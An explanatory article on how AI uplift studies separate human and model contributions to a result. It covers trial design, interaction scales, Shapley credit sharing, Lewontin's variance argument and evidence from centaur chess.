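# Separating Human and Model Contributions When Measuring AI Uplift

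## What does an uplift study measure, and why does it matter who uses the model?

An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with a stated alternative, usually the ordinary internet. AI developers and governments use such studies to judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Economists use the same design to measure productivity. The result depends on both the model and the person using it, called the operator, so the same model can look dangerous in one study and nearly useless in another.

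The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of hard troubleshooting questions about laboratory work with viruses. The leading reasoning model of 2025 outscored 94% of expert virologists on it (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Models have kept that lead, with Claude Mythos 5.1 scoring 0.58 against an expert average of 0.221 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), beginners spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, and 5.2% of those given the best models of mid-2025 finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

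Both results can be right. On the test, the model answered questions that experts had already put into words. In the laboratory, a beginner had to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it, judge the model's advice and carry it out by hand.

### A comparison nobody can observe directly

Ana's uplift on a task is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the score she would get with the model and Y(0) is the score she would get without it at the same moment. Statisticians call these scores potential outcomes because only one of them ever occurs. Once Ana has done the task with the model, she knows too much to do it afresh without it. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces the logic of uplift studies to this framework. The word "uplift" suggests improvement, but the difference can be zero or negative, which is why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled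 Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral term "treatment effect".

Since nobody can observe Ana's uplift, researchers estimate an average over many people, which is the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0). They cannot get it by comparing people who chose to use the model with people who did not. Suppose that keen, able people succeed at some task 60% of the time and everyone else succeeds 30% of the time, with or without the model. If the first group uses the model and the second doesn't, the model will appear to add 30 percentage points despite having no effect.

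Random assignment means that who gets the model doesn't depend on who they are. If the groups are large enough, those with and without the model will have roughly the same mix of talent, motivation and past experience, so the scores of people without the model show what the others would have scored without it. Smaller groups can differ by chance, so researchers sometimes balance them deliberately. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with 527 usable teams. The organisers tried to give each of three groups the same proportion of people at every level of experience with language models.

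That kind of balance makes the comparison fair, but uplift can still differ from person to person. Suppose a model raises beginners' success rate on a task from 10% to 30% and leaves experts' at 80%. Accurate trials of this same model would find an average uplift of 20 points among beginners, zero among experts, and 10 points in a group with equal numbers of each.

### The parts of a trial

In an uplift study, the treatment arm does a task with the model, and the control arm does the same task without it. Uplift is measured relative to what the control arm can do with the resources it is allowed. In safety studies, these usually include basic internet access, but keeping AI away from the control arm has become difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now build AI into their results and that participants can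 consult a commercial chatbot after hours. Useful help from either source raises the control arm's score and shrinks the measured uplift.

The outcome measure is whatever the researchers count, such as correct answers, completed procedures or hours taken. A narrow measure can overstate or understate uplift. A model that makes reports longer and more fluent may raise a grader's marks without making anyone more competent, and a pass-or-fail measure at the end of a long procedure will miss people who didn't finish but got much further than they would have without the model.

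Most trials report the average effect of being offered the model, which differs from the effect of using it. If the offer raises success by 6 points and only 60% of people use the model, the effect among those users is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 points, provided the offer didn't affect the rest. An employer deciding whether to buy licences for a whole office wants the first figure, while the second is more useful to someone worried about a determined attacker, who will certainly use the model.

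Zhang and colleagues found that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample. It doesn't show whether the participants resemble the people a safety team worries about, so a careful statement of the result also includes the population, the task, the model and the alternative it was compared with.

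### Knowing the subject and knowing how to use the model

People who use a model can differ in at least two ways, their domain expertise and their collaborative skill. Domain expertise is knowledge and practical skill in the subject, apart from any skill with AI. Collaborative skill is the ability to get good results from a model, as distinct from the ability to do the task unaided. Suppose a retired accountant and her grandson each use a chatbot to fill in a complicated tax return. The accountant has domain expertise but has never used a chatbot. She types one vague question, gets a generic reply and gives up, though she would have spotted at once that an allowance in the return had expired. Her grandson uses chatbots all day and has collaborative skill. He uploads the documents, asks the model to list its assumptions, and runs the calculation again in a fresh conversation, but he misses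 the expired allowance.

There is some evidence that the ability to solve problems with an AI system differs from the ability to solve them alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found this difference in benchmark data on 667 people. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. People who were better at inferring other people's perspectives did better with the AI, but no better without it. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports the statistical margin for the distinction as a difference in predictive fit of 50.9, with a standard error of 10.2. That is a clear separation, although solving test questions alone is only a rough stand-in for professional expertise.

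In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered pathogen, Anthropic split the two skills between different people by teaming five PhD-level biologists with specialists in using language models. Teams whose biologist knew plant disease scored only slightly higher than teams with a general microbiologist, and the graders could not reliably tell their plans apart. This suggests that a good model and a skilled user can make up for much missing specialist knowledge. But there were only five teams, and all of them had both a language-model specialist and a biologist with a doctorate, so the exercise cannot show what the language-model specialists added or how a beginner would have done.

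Subject knowledge and skill at using the model also reinforce each other. In the same round of testing, science fellows at Anthropic found that they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that got any useful answers, and users who knew how to challenge the model caught errors that others carried forward. A person can learn to ask "are you sure?" in an afternoon, but needs longer to learn which of forty steps to ask it about.

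Elicitation is researchers' term for getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and checking. Testing teams do this deliberately, while ordinary users do it as well as they can. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about AI capability, cites work by the evaluation group METR in which, on certain tasks, better elicitation made more difference than switching to another version of the model. It concludes that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it describes only a testing configuration.

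### Four quantities that one word can hide

Much confusion about uplift comes from treating one of the following as if it were another.

| Quantity | What it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | What an operator achieves without the model | Control arm of a trial; expert baselines on a test |
| Model alone | What the model achieves with a fixed prompt or automated setup and nobody steering it | Benchmark |
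| Person with model | What a particular kind of operator achieves with it | Treatment arm of a trial |
| Model with the best available operator | What the most capable user anyone can find gets out of it | Expert red-team exercise, roughly |

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually with automatic scoring. When a model beats experts on a benchmark, the comparison is between the model alone and the experts alone. In the expert baselines that Zhang and colleagues used, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. Such a comparison doesn't measure how well another person would do with the model's help. A language model that cannot physically do laboratory work also can't be scored alone on that work, only on a written substitute for it.

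In a red-team exercise, people probe a model interactively for harmful capabilities or weak safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats benchmarks and red-teaming as tests of the model, and controlled studies as tests of its effect on people. Because the testers are often experts with time to experiment, red-teaming comes closest to the fourth quantity, but measures it poorly. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that the exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could act on it, and that they rarely include a group working without AI. Testers who rate "uplift" after such an exercise therefore have to imagine how that group would have done. In Anthropic's exercise, two chemistry experts judged the model's help comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0 on a scale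 of 0 to 4. The experts worked on different scenarios, which could explain the split, but the panel is too small to rule out differences between the experts themselves.

An uplift trial usually measures only the person alone and the person with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues want to add a third condition, the model working alone on the same tasks, and they define two ratios. The uplift ratio divides the joint score of person and model by the person's solo score. The synergy ratio divides the joint score by the person's or the model's solo score, whichever is higher. Suppose beginners score 10 alone and 50 with the model, and the model scores 70 alone. The uplift ratio is 5, but the synergy ratio is 50 ÷ 70, or about 0.7, so the beginners would have done better to submit the model's answers unchanged. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern in their own data, where models greatly improved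 novices' scores but often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help.

An uplift ratio doesn't show absolute success rates, so a rise from 1% to 5% gives the same ratio as a rise from 10% to 50%. If nobody in the control arm succeeds but someone using the model does, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning sign that the model has made something newly possible. But if only one person in fifty could succeed without the model, a small control arm may not have included any of them.

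If a model can complete a task by itself, the best available operator should do at least as well as the model alone, because they can always pass on its answer unchanged. An ordinary operator may do worse. The same benchmark score can therefore overstate what beginners will achieve with a model and understate what its most skilled users will achieve.

### How well people use it now, and how well they could

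One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies conflate how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they would perform with the same model after a few years of getting better at using it. Only the user's skill differs between the two cases.

For many purposes, present use matters most, as when a hospital chooses software for its current staff to use next spring. But a decision to release a model has consequences for as long as people can access the model, and if the developer publishes the weights (the numerical parameters that make the model run), there is no reliable way to recall them. Over that time, users practise, share techniques and build tools around the model. Misuse also depends less on the average user than on the few who try hardest, and they have strong reasons to practise. At least one developer has written something like this into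 its safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which the resources testers put into elicitation should be extrapolated to those available to the relevant threat actors.

Trials measure how people use models now because researchers can only recruit today's users. Participants bring their current habits, perhaps get a few hours of training, and work for some hours or weeks. Running a trial long enough to observe years of practice would not help much, because the model would be out of date before the trial ended and the control group would by then encounter newer AI all over the internet. Hong and colleagues caution that their result may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, partly because beginners will probably get better at using models.

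The best users today are some guide to ordinary users a few years from now, to the extent that good habits spread and developers build them into the product. How good a guide they are is uncertain, because nobody has years of practice with a new model. Even the best current users may fall short of what is possible, and some of what they know may never spread.

The wording of safety thresholds leaves open how experienced the user is with the model. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. This specifies users' domain expertise but not their skill at working with the model. Someone with such a degree would fit the description whether they first used the model last week or had used it every day for three years.

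## Can a joint result be divided between the person and the model?

If researchers could subtract the operator's contribution from a result, it would matter less who the operator was. They can do this exactly only if the model adds the same amount for every operator. Otherwise, the same data allow several divisions, and researchers must choose one based on what the division is for.

Y(o, m) is the success rate of operators of type o with model m, and m = 0 means no model. The table gives exact rates for an invented task, so chance does not affect what follows.

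| Operator | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 40% |
| Expert | 50% | 90% |
| Nobody | – | 60% |

Suppose experts reached only 80% with the model. The model would then add 30 percentage points for both novices and experts, and expertise would add 40 points with or without the model. Of the 70 points between a novice working alone and an expert with the model, 30 would come from the model and 40 from expertise. The result could be written as Y(o, m) = a + b(o) + c(m), where a is a starting level, b(o) depends only on the operator, and c(m) depends only on the model.

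No such formula fits the real table, because the model adds 30 points for novices and 40 for experts. Statisticians call this difference an interaction and calculate it as Y(expert, model) − Y(expert, 0) − Y(novice, model) + Y(novice, 0) = 90 − 50 − 40 + 10 = 10 points. Those 10 points appear only when expertise and the model are both present, so the success rates give no reason to assign them to one rather than the other.

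### Who gains more depends on the scale

Experts gain more from the model in percentage points, but novices gain more in proportion to where they started.

| Effect of the model | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points added | 30 | 40 |
| Success rate multiplied by | 4 | 1.8 |
| Increase in log-odds | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Failures cut by | a third | four fifths |

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The model raises a novice's odds from 1/9 to 2/3, a factor of 6, and an expert's from 1 to 9, a factor of 9. The natural logarithms of these factors are about 1.8 and 2.2. Novices lead on the ratio scale partly because someone who already succeeds half the time cannot do more than twice as well.

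The same reversal appears in real data. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses lung cancer risks of 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.67% for asbestos alone, 0.95% for smoking alone and 4.5% for both. The combined increase exceeds the sum of the two separate increases by about 3 percentage points, so the two causes reinforce each other on the difference scale. On the ratio scale, their combined effect is smaller than the product of their separate effects. Smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, which would give a combined factor of about 53, but the actual factor is 41.

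If both factors have some effect, they must interact on the difference scale or the ratio scale, and possibly on both. The statement "the benefit of AI depends on expertise" therefore means very little without the scale. In the additive version of the example, the model adds 30 points for everyone, but it multiplies novices' success by 4 and experts' by 1.6.

The difference scale is the right one for most practical decisions because it measures the number of extra successes. VanderWeele and Knol imagine having 100 doses of a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is larger in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses would cure three extra people in that group and five in the second. Similarly, 100 licences for the hypothetical model would produce 30 extra successes among novices and 40 among experts, even though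 the model quadruples the novices' success rate.

The ratio scale is more suitable for studying how a process works. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, favors it where early causes create a vulnerable group and later causes act on that group. The AI equivalent would be a task in which the model helped only with planning, and the person's expertise mattered only in carrying out the plan. The success rate would be the chance of a good plan times the chance of executing it, so the model would multiply everyone's success rate by the same factor. In the invented task the factors are 4 and 1.8, so that task must work differently.

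### Credit depends on the order

Suppose two firms start with novices working alone and end with experts using the model, and both go from 10% to 90%. The first firm buys the model, which adds 30 points, and then trains its staff, which adds 50. The second trains its staff first, which adds 40 points, and then buys the model, which adds another 40. The firms end up with equally skilled staff and the same software, but the model added 30 of the 80 points in the first firm and 40 in the second.

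In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed getting around this by averaging each contribution over every possible order. The model's share is then (30 + 40) ÷ 2 = 35 points, and the share of expertise is (50 + 40) ÷ 2 = 45 points. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes this average as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. A "player" can be anything that contributes to a joint result, including a skill or a piece of software.

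The main argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every group receive equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are combined into one, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

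Shapley's own paper had three axioms, because it merged efficiency with the null-player condition, as *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out.

The two-player case shows how these conditions determine the answer. Subtracting the novice's 10% from every success rate doesn't affect the shares, as *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) notes. After the subtraction, the model alone adds 30 points, expertise alone adds 40, and the two together add 80. These 80 points can be split into three parts. The first is the 30 points that the model adds with or without expertise, so the null-player condition gives them all to the model. Expertise gets the second part, 40 points, for the same reason. The third part is the 10 points that require both. Neither player can produce any of these without the other, so symmetry and efficiency give each player five. Additivity allows the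 parts to be summed, which gives the model 35 points and expertise 45.

The rule's only contentious step is dividing the last 10 points equally, and other rules divide them differently. A chronological rule credits each contributor with what it added when it arrived, so if expertise came first, expertise and the model get 40 points each. This rule satisfies the other three axioms but violates symmetry. Sharing the 10 points in proportion to the 30 and the 40 would give the model 34.3 points and expertise 45.7, but would violate additivity. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that the Shapley value is unique only because it has to satisfy all the axioms at once. No experiment could settle which rule is correct, because they are all consistent with every success rate in the table.

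The Shapley value is therefore a convention for sharing credit, and whether it is a good one depends on what the credit is supposed to achieve. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, consider a creator who can reach the same end product by several routes, such as a programmer who can build a feature on an existing library or write it from scratch. They prove that under the four axioms, credit can depend only on the route she took. Suppose the library already provides everything needed for an excellent feature, while her own version would be poor. She would get no credit for using the library and full credit for writing her own version, so a programmer who wants credit will write the poor one. Doron-Arad and Mossel also describe a rule that removes this incentive by dividing the value equally among everyone whose work matters on at least one available route. This rule cannot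 satisfy additivity, and it gives credit to people whose work nobody used.

### Comparing the pair with the model alone

Compared with the model's unaided score of 60%, the joint score is 20 points lower with a novice and 30 points higher with an expert. The synergy ratio is therefore below 1 for the novice and above 1 for the expert.

Unlike the question of who gains more, this contrast does not depend on the scale. Adding a novice lowers the result from 60% to 40% and adding an expert raises it to 90%, and any sensible scale keeps these values in the same order. *Annual Research Review* makes the same exception for factors that raise risk in one group and lower it in another.

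The unaided score also allows a second, equally reasonable Shapley calculation, in which the players are the whole expert and the model, and the starting point is nobody doing the task. The expert alone reaches 50%, the model alone 60% and the pair 90%. If the expert comes first, the expert gets 50 points and the model 40. If the model comes first, it gets 60 and the expert 30. The averages are 40 for the expert and 50 for the model. In the earlier calculation, expertise got 45 and the model 35. The model now has the larger share, although the expert, the model and the 90% are the same, because the earlier calculation divided only the improvement on what a novice could do and this one divides the whole result.

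Kumar and colleagues found the same sensitivity in using Shapley values to explain a machine-learning model's predictions, where the players are the model's inputs. Listing an exact duplicate of one input as a separate player changes the other inputs' shares, even though the predictions stay the same.

The second calculation gives a stranger answer for a novice. The novice alone reaches 10%, the model alone 60% and the pair 40%, so the model is credited with 45 points and the novice with −5. Doron-Arad and Mossel avoid negative credit by assuming that an extra contributor never makes the result worse. That assumption is natural for authors and software libraries, but it fails when a person overrules good advice.

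### Why shares of variance do not help

The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why a joint result can be hard to divide in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), during a dispute about how much of people's intelligence was due to their genes. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, he wrote, their contributions can be measured by counting each man's bricks. But if one man lays all the bricks and the other makes the mortar, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Counting how many words of a report came from a chatbot can be absurd in the same way, if the person's contribution was to ask the right question.

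Some researchers try to do better by following the conversation between the person and the model. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) criticises methods that trace who wrote or edited each passage, because they start only after the goals are set. It instead tracks who introduced or changed each goal and requirement, including cases where one side indirectly influenced the other's thinking. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) reports that in research of this kind, AI seemed to have little influence on a project's overall direction and more on small decisions that users didn't always notice. This tracking is useful, but it doesn't measure uplift, because a transcript can show that the model suggested a requirement first without showing whether the person would soon have thought of it anyway.

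Statisticians usually respond to Lewontin's problem by dividing the variation in results rather than the result itself. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and analysis of variance splits it into parts associated with each factor and with their interaction. Lewontin objected that the split describes a particular population and that we learn little from it about how the causes work.

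The invented task shows why. If half the people in a study are experts, and half the experts and half the novices have the model, differences between operators account for 62% of the variance between the four groups and the model accounts for 37%. If only one person in ten is an expert, the operators' share falls to 43% and the model's rises to 57%, even though the success rates in the table are the same. If everyone has the model, its share is zero, although it still adds 30 points to the novices' success rate and 40 to the experts'.

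Lewontin showed that removing one source of variation can increase the total. Suppose one person in a hundred is an expert, the rest are novices, and half of each group has the model. The variance between the groups is then about 247. If all the novices are trained to expert level, it rises to 400, because the model makes a bigger difference to experts.

Lewontin allowed one exception, when effects add, because the differences between genotypes are then the same in every environment and it doesn't matter which genotypes or environments are common. But he warned against treating a small measured interaction as evidence that effects add, since a study covering a narrow range of conditions will often miss most of the interaction. In both mixes of operators above, the interaction accounts for less than 1% of the variance, even though it is a quarter of what the model adds for experts.

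Later writers have mostly accepted the argument and disagreed about its details. When a journal reprinted the paper, Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, judged that several of its correct points were still under-appreciated. *Diversity and its causes* discusses whether an analysis should use the population that history produced, an even mixture, or one that suits the researcher's interests, each of which could give a different answer. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, is more critical and complains that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between an effect and a factor that someone could measure. The complaint also applies to the invented task, where "expertise" adds 40 points only in the sense that experts score 40 points more than novices. The table does not show whether that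 difference comes from knowing the subject, spotting errors or something else experts tend to have.

### Questions that do have answers

When the person and the model interact, there is no unique way to divide the credit, but the strength of each cause can still be measured. It can be defined as the change in the result when that cause moves from one stated level to another and everything else stays at a stated level. By this definition, the model's effect is 30 points for novices and 40 for experts, and the effect of expertise is 40 points without the model and 50 with it. The interaction is 10 points on the difference scale. None of these figures depends on how many experts there are or on whether the person or the model came first.

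Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. He thought this was impossible for complex human traits because nobody can raise the same genotype in many different environments. Uplift researchers have an easier task because they can give identical copies of a model to many people.

Researchers can randomly assign access to the model but not years of laboratory experience, and experts may differ from novices in age, confidence or motivation as well as knowledge. The model's effect for a given kind of operator is therefore easier to establish than the effect of expertise itself, even before considering estimation and sample size. A trial that recruits only novices fills in just the top row of the table, so it can measure what the model adds for novices but not what expertise adds or whether experts would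 gain more from the model.

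## What did computer-assisted chess show about the human share?

Chess allows a wider comparison than a trial of novices alone, because strong and weak players have competed with and without computers since 1998, and chess programs, or engines, have also competed by themselves. A person and an engine playing as one side are called a centaur. The Elo rating, calculated from a player's past results, is the standard measure of unaided skill. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win.

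### The amateurs who beat the grandmasters

Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. The next year, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format called Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult a PC. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers the two drew 3–3. He concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to establish that, but later, larger datasets also suggest it.

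León remained an event for elite players until 2002. Amateurs were later able to compete in the PAL/CSS tournaments, eight online events held from 2005 to 2008 and named after their sponsors, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele*. Under "freestyle" rules, a team could use any people and any computers it liked. Ozymandias (2019), a forum member who wrote a short history of centaur chess, puts the total prize money at $132,000 and thinks the money gave amateurs a reason to show what they could do.

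Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first event. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gave their US ratings as 1685 and 1398 and noted that their opponents included grandmasters rated about 1,000 points higher. At that gap, the rating formula predicts that the weaker player will score about one point in 300 games. Kasparov famously concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

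Reports from the time support the first half of this claim. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), two versions of the Hydra supercomputer were eliminated before the quarter-finals, and the only unattended machine to reach that stage lost badly to a grandmaster with a weaker computer. Cramton and Stephen used three ordinary PCs. They were not merely lucky in the final, since they also scored 6 out of 7 in the qualifier and 6.5 out of 8 in the main event, finishing a full point clear both times.

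The better process is harder to identify. Kasparov credited the pair's skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. Their own account, ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), describes how they picked two or three candidate moves, divided up the analysis and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, whose tendencies they knew well. But the first strength they list is opening preparation. They won the final 2.5–1.5 thanks to a single decisive game, in which Stephen chose an opening he had tested in hundreds of games in the server's engine-play section. His sixteenth move came from a correspondence game he had found months before. By then, the pair had two minutes more on the clock than they had started with, while their opponent had used about six.

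That preparation was chess knowledge, but ratings barely measure it because rated games depend on what a player can remember and calculate alone. Calling Stephen a weak player therefore understates what he knew about the positions that mattered. The method also had limits, and the pair nearly lost a game in the quarter-final because they could not work out a complicated position in the time they had.

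Nobody recorded how the other teams worked, so the only evidence that their process was inferior is that they lost. Most amateurs lost. About 50 teams entered the qualifier, which was compulsory for players without titles, but only two teams without a titled player reached the quarter-finals, and one was the unattended machine. Titled players with computers took the other six places, and a few days before the final, ChessBase judged that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in the world. The tournament shows that a low rating did not rule out winning, but it does not show that chess strength had stopped helping on average.

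### Did centaurs play better than engines?

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tried to judge the moves instead of the game results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he compared 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. A performance was a set of games by one competitor, with at least 100 moves to analyse. In a previous study, Regan had judged the moves with a later version of the engine Rybka. Many freestyle teams had used early versions of Rybka, and he worried that this might bias the results, so he switched to Stockfish 4, a rival engine released in 2013.

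Freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 in a ranking by how often moves matched Stockfish's first choice. They fell slightly short of the engines when ranked by average error, meaning how much worse their moves were by Stockfish's evaluation.

The disagreement most likely arose because centaurs played a different kind of game. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, found that people steered games towards forcing positions, where only one move avoids disaster or keeps an advantage. Any strong player tends to find that move, so players match the engine more often in these positions without being more skilled. In a sample of the strongest freestyle and engine games, they estimated that a player rated 3050 would match the engine's first choice 65.0% of the time in the freestyle positions and 59.5% in the engines'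 positions.

The engines with the lowest average error also had the advantage of more time. They played in matches run by the Computer Engine Grand Tournament, a testing group, and had two hours for their first 40 moves. Freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move. A count of the top 100 also describes the extremes rather than the typical team.

Regan and colleagues rated the play in three PAL/CSS finals at 3106, compared with 2985 for leading engines of the same period, after adjusting for how forcing the positions were. With a 121-point rating lead, the centaurs (humans playing with engines) would have an expected score of about two thirds against the engines. But the engines' games contained many long endings, and leaving out everything after move 60 reduces the lead to 56 points, for an expected score of about 58%.

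Centaurs probably had an edge in 2007 and 2008, but these figures don't show how much of it came from the humans. The finalists were the teams that had already done best. They could also run several engines on several computers, while each engine in the comparison ran on a single processor core.

### The same players with and without engines

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, studied which people did well with chess engines. They collected data from the official centaur and engine tournaments up to 2017, identified 112 entrants who belonged to the international chess federation, and added those players' conventional games since 2000. In engine events the program chooses every move, but a person still selects and tunes the program and builds its opening database.

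| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Games that ended in a draw | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length in single turns | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| Change in chance of winning for each extra 183 points of unaided rating | +22 points | None detectable | None detectable |

The 183 points are one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the players' ratings were spread. In conventional chess, a player rated that much higher was 22 percentage points more likely to win and 16 percentage points less likely to lose. When players used engines, the link between rating and winning disappeared. Expertise was therefore worth much less to chess players who had engines, whereas in the invented task it was worth more to people who had the model.

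Players with higher unaided ratings were still somewhat less likely to lose centaur games. Krakowski and colleagues call this effect negligible, at 0.01%, but that figure is for a single rating point. Over 183 points it comes to roughly 2 percentage points, compared with 16 in conventional games. This small effect would add up over the rating gap between a club player and a grandmaster.

Past results in centaur chess were a better predictor. A player one standard deviation higher on that measure was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. Past results in engine events also predicted fewer losses there, but this finding is fragile because it rests on only 122 games, and it lost statistical significance in the 74 games with a known engine rating.

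Something about these competitors therefore persisted from one centaur event to the next. Krakowski and colleagues interpret it as an ability to work with engines. Tournament practice doesn't seem to explain it, since the effect remains after adjusting for how many centaur games each person had played. People who had used a greater variety of engines also lost less often. But past results reflect anything that stays with a competitor, including a faster computer or a private file of openings. The analysis adjusts for team size and, in just over half the centaur games, for engine rating, but not for hardware.

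The winners' backgrounds fit the idea of a separate skill. Krakowski and colleagues traced 12 of the 20 people who had won centaur or engine tournaments. Ten had studied computing or data science and worked in those fields, and the six with official chess ratings averaged a modest 1,994. But many people who enter computer chess tournaments presumably work with computers, so it is hard to know how much a computing background helped without the same information about the losers.

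The paper also makes the stronger claim that skill with engines is unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. The main test compares each player only with the same player at other times, to see whether people became better centaurs as their ratings rose. Most adults' ratings don't change much, and the test doesn't measure whether grandmasters make better centaurs than club players.

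### Four ways the result could mislead

The best players did not avoid centaur events at first, which matters because their absence could have made chess skill look useless. In 2005, the average rating was 2,462 in centaur games and 2,487 in conventional ones. Strong players drifted away later, which Krakowski and colleagues attribute to their skill having lost its value, but the findings hold when the researchers look only at 2005 to 2008.

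Similar averages do not rule out a subtler kind of selection. A grandmaster might enter a centaur event on chess skill alone, but a weak player who is also bad with computers has little reason to enter. The weak players who did enter would then be unusually good with engines, and chess skill would look less useful in the data than it would among people chosen at random.

Small samples are mainly a problem for the engine events. If 77% of 122 games ended in draws, only about 28 had a winner, so failing to detect an effect is weak evidence that none exists. The researchers tried to address this with a Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent, and it favoured no meaningful effect of unaided rating in either format. The centaur result deserves more weight because it is based on about 400 decisive games.

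The engine's strength did not predict results either, because most competitors had similar engines. Anyone could download a leading one free or buy one for about $60. As with Lewontin's shares of variance, a factor that everyone has cannot explain the differences between them. Engines still mattered, since a player without one would have lost almost every game.

Draws could also hide real differences between teams. One team may outplay another and still not win, and this happens more often as both sides get closer to perfect play. Engines brought all teams closer to it. Krakowski and colleagues used a later engine to look for unusually bad moves and found them in centaur games at only 0.16 times the rate in conventional games. The effect of chess skill may therefore be missing partly because some differences in skill no longer changed the result. But draws cannot be the whole explanation,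 because past centaur results still predicted wins in the same games.

For a similar reason, tournament scores cannot measure uplift. If both sides get an engine, both play better, but the average score is still half a point each. The large fall in bad moves is closer to a measure of uplift.

### How long the advantage lasted

By November 2013, the best engines playing alone had almost reached the level of the earlier PAL/CSS finalists. Regan and colleagues rated the engines at 3083, and chance could explain the difference from the finalists' 3106. Centaurs could use the newer engines too, but in a preliminary analysis of a large freestyle event in early 2014, the same researchers found no overall improvement over engines playing alone.

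People could still win, however. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a contest between 30 invited players from freestyle, computer and correspondence chess, all free to choose their own tools. Anson Williams and his team of helpers finished a point ahead of Alvin Alcala (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014).

Alcala's methods suggest how people might win without playing better moves on average. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how he prepared an opening specifically for one opponent, an engine that was predictable because it played automatically. A measure of move quality would miss most of the value of this preparation. The advantage seems to have disappeared within a few years. In 2017, an engine called Zor won a freestyle tournament with a $20,000 prize fund, and the best centaur came third. On this evidence, engines matched centaurs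 for quality of play by about 2014 and could beat them in competition by 2017, although a single tournament is weak support for the later date.

Correspondence chess gives people a better chance to contribute, because they have days to think about each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) contrasts this with Hans Berliner, who won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses.

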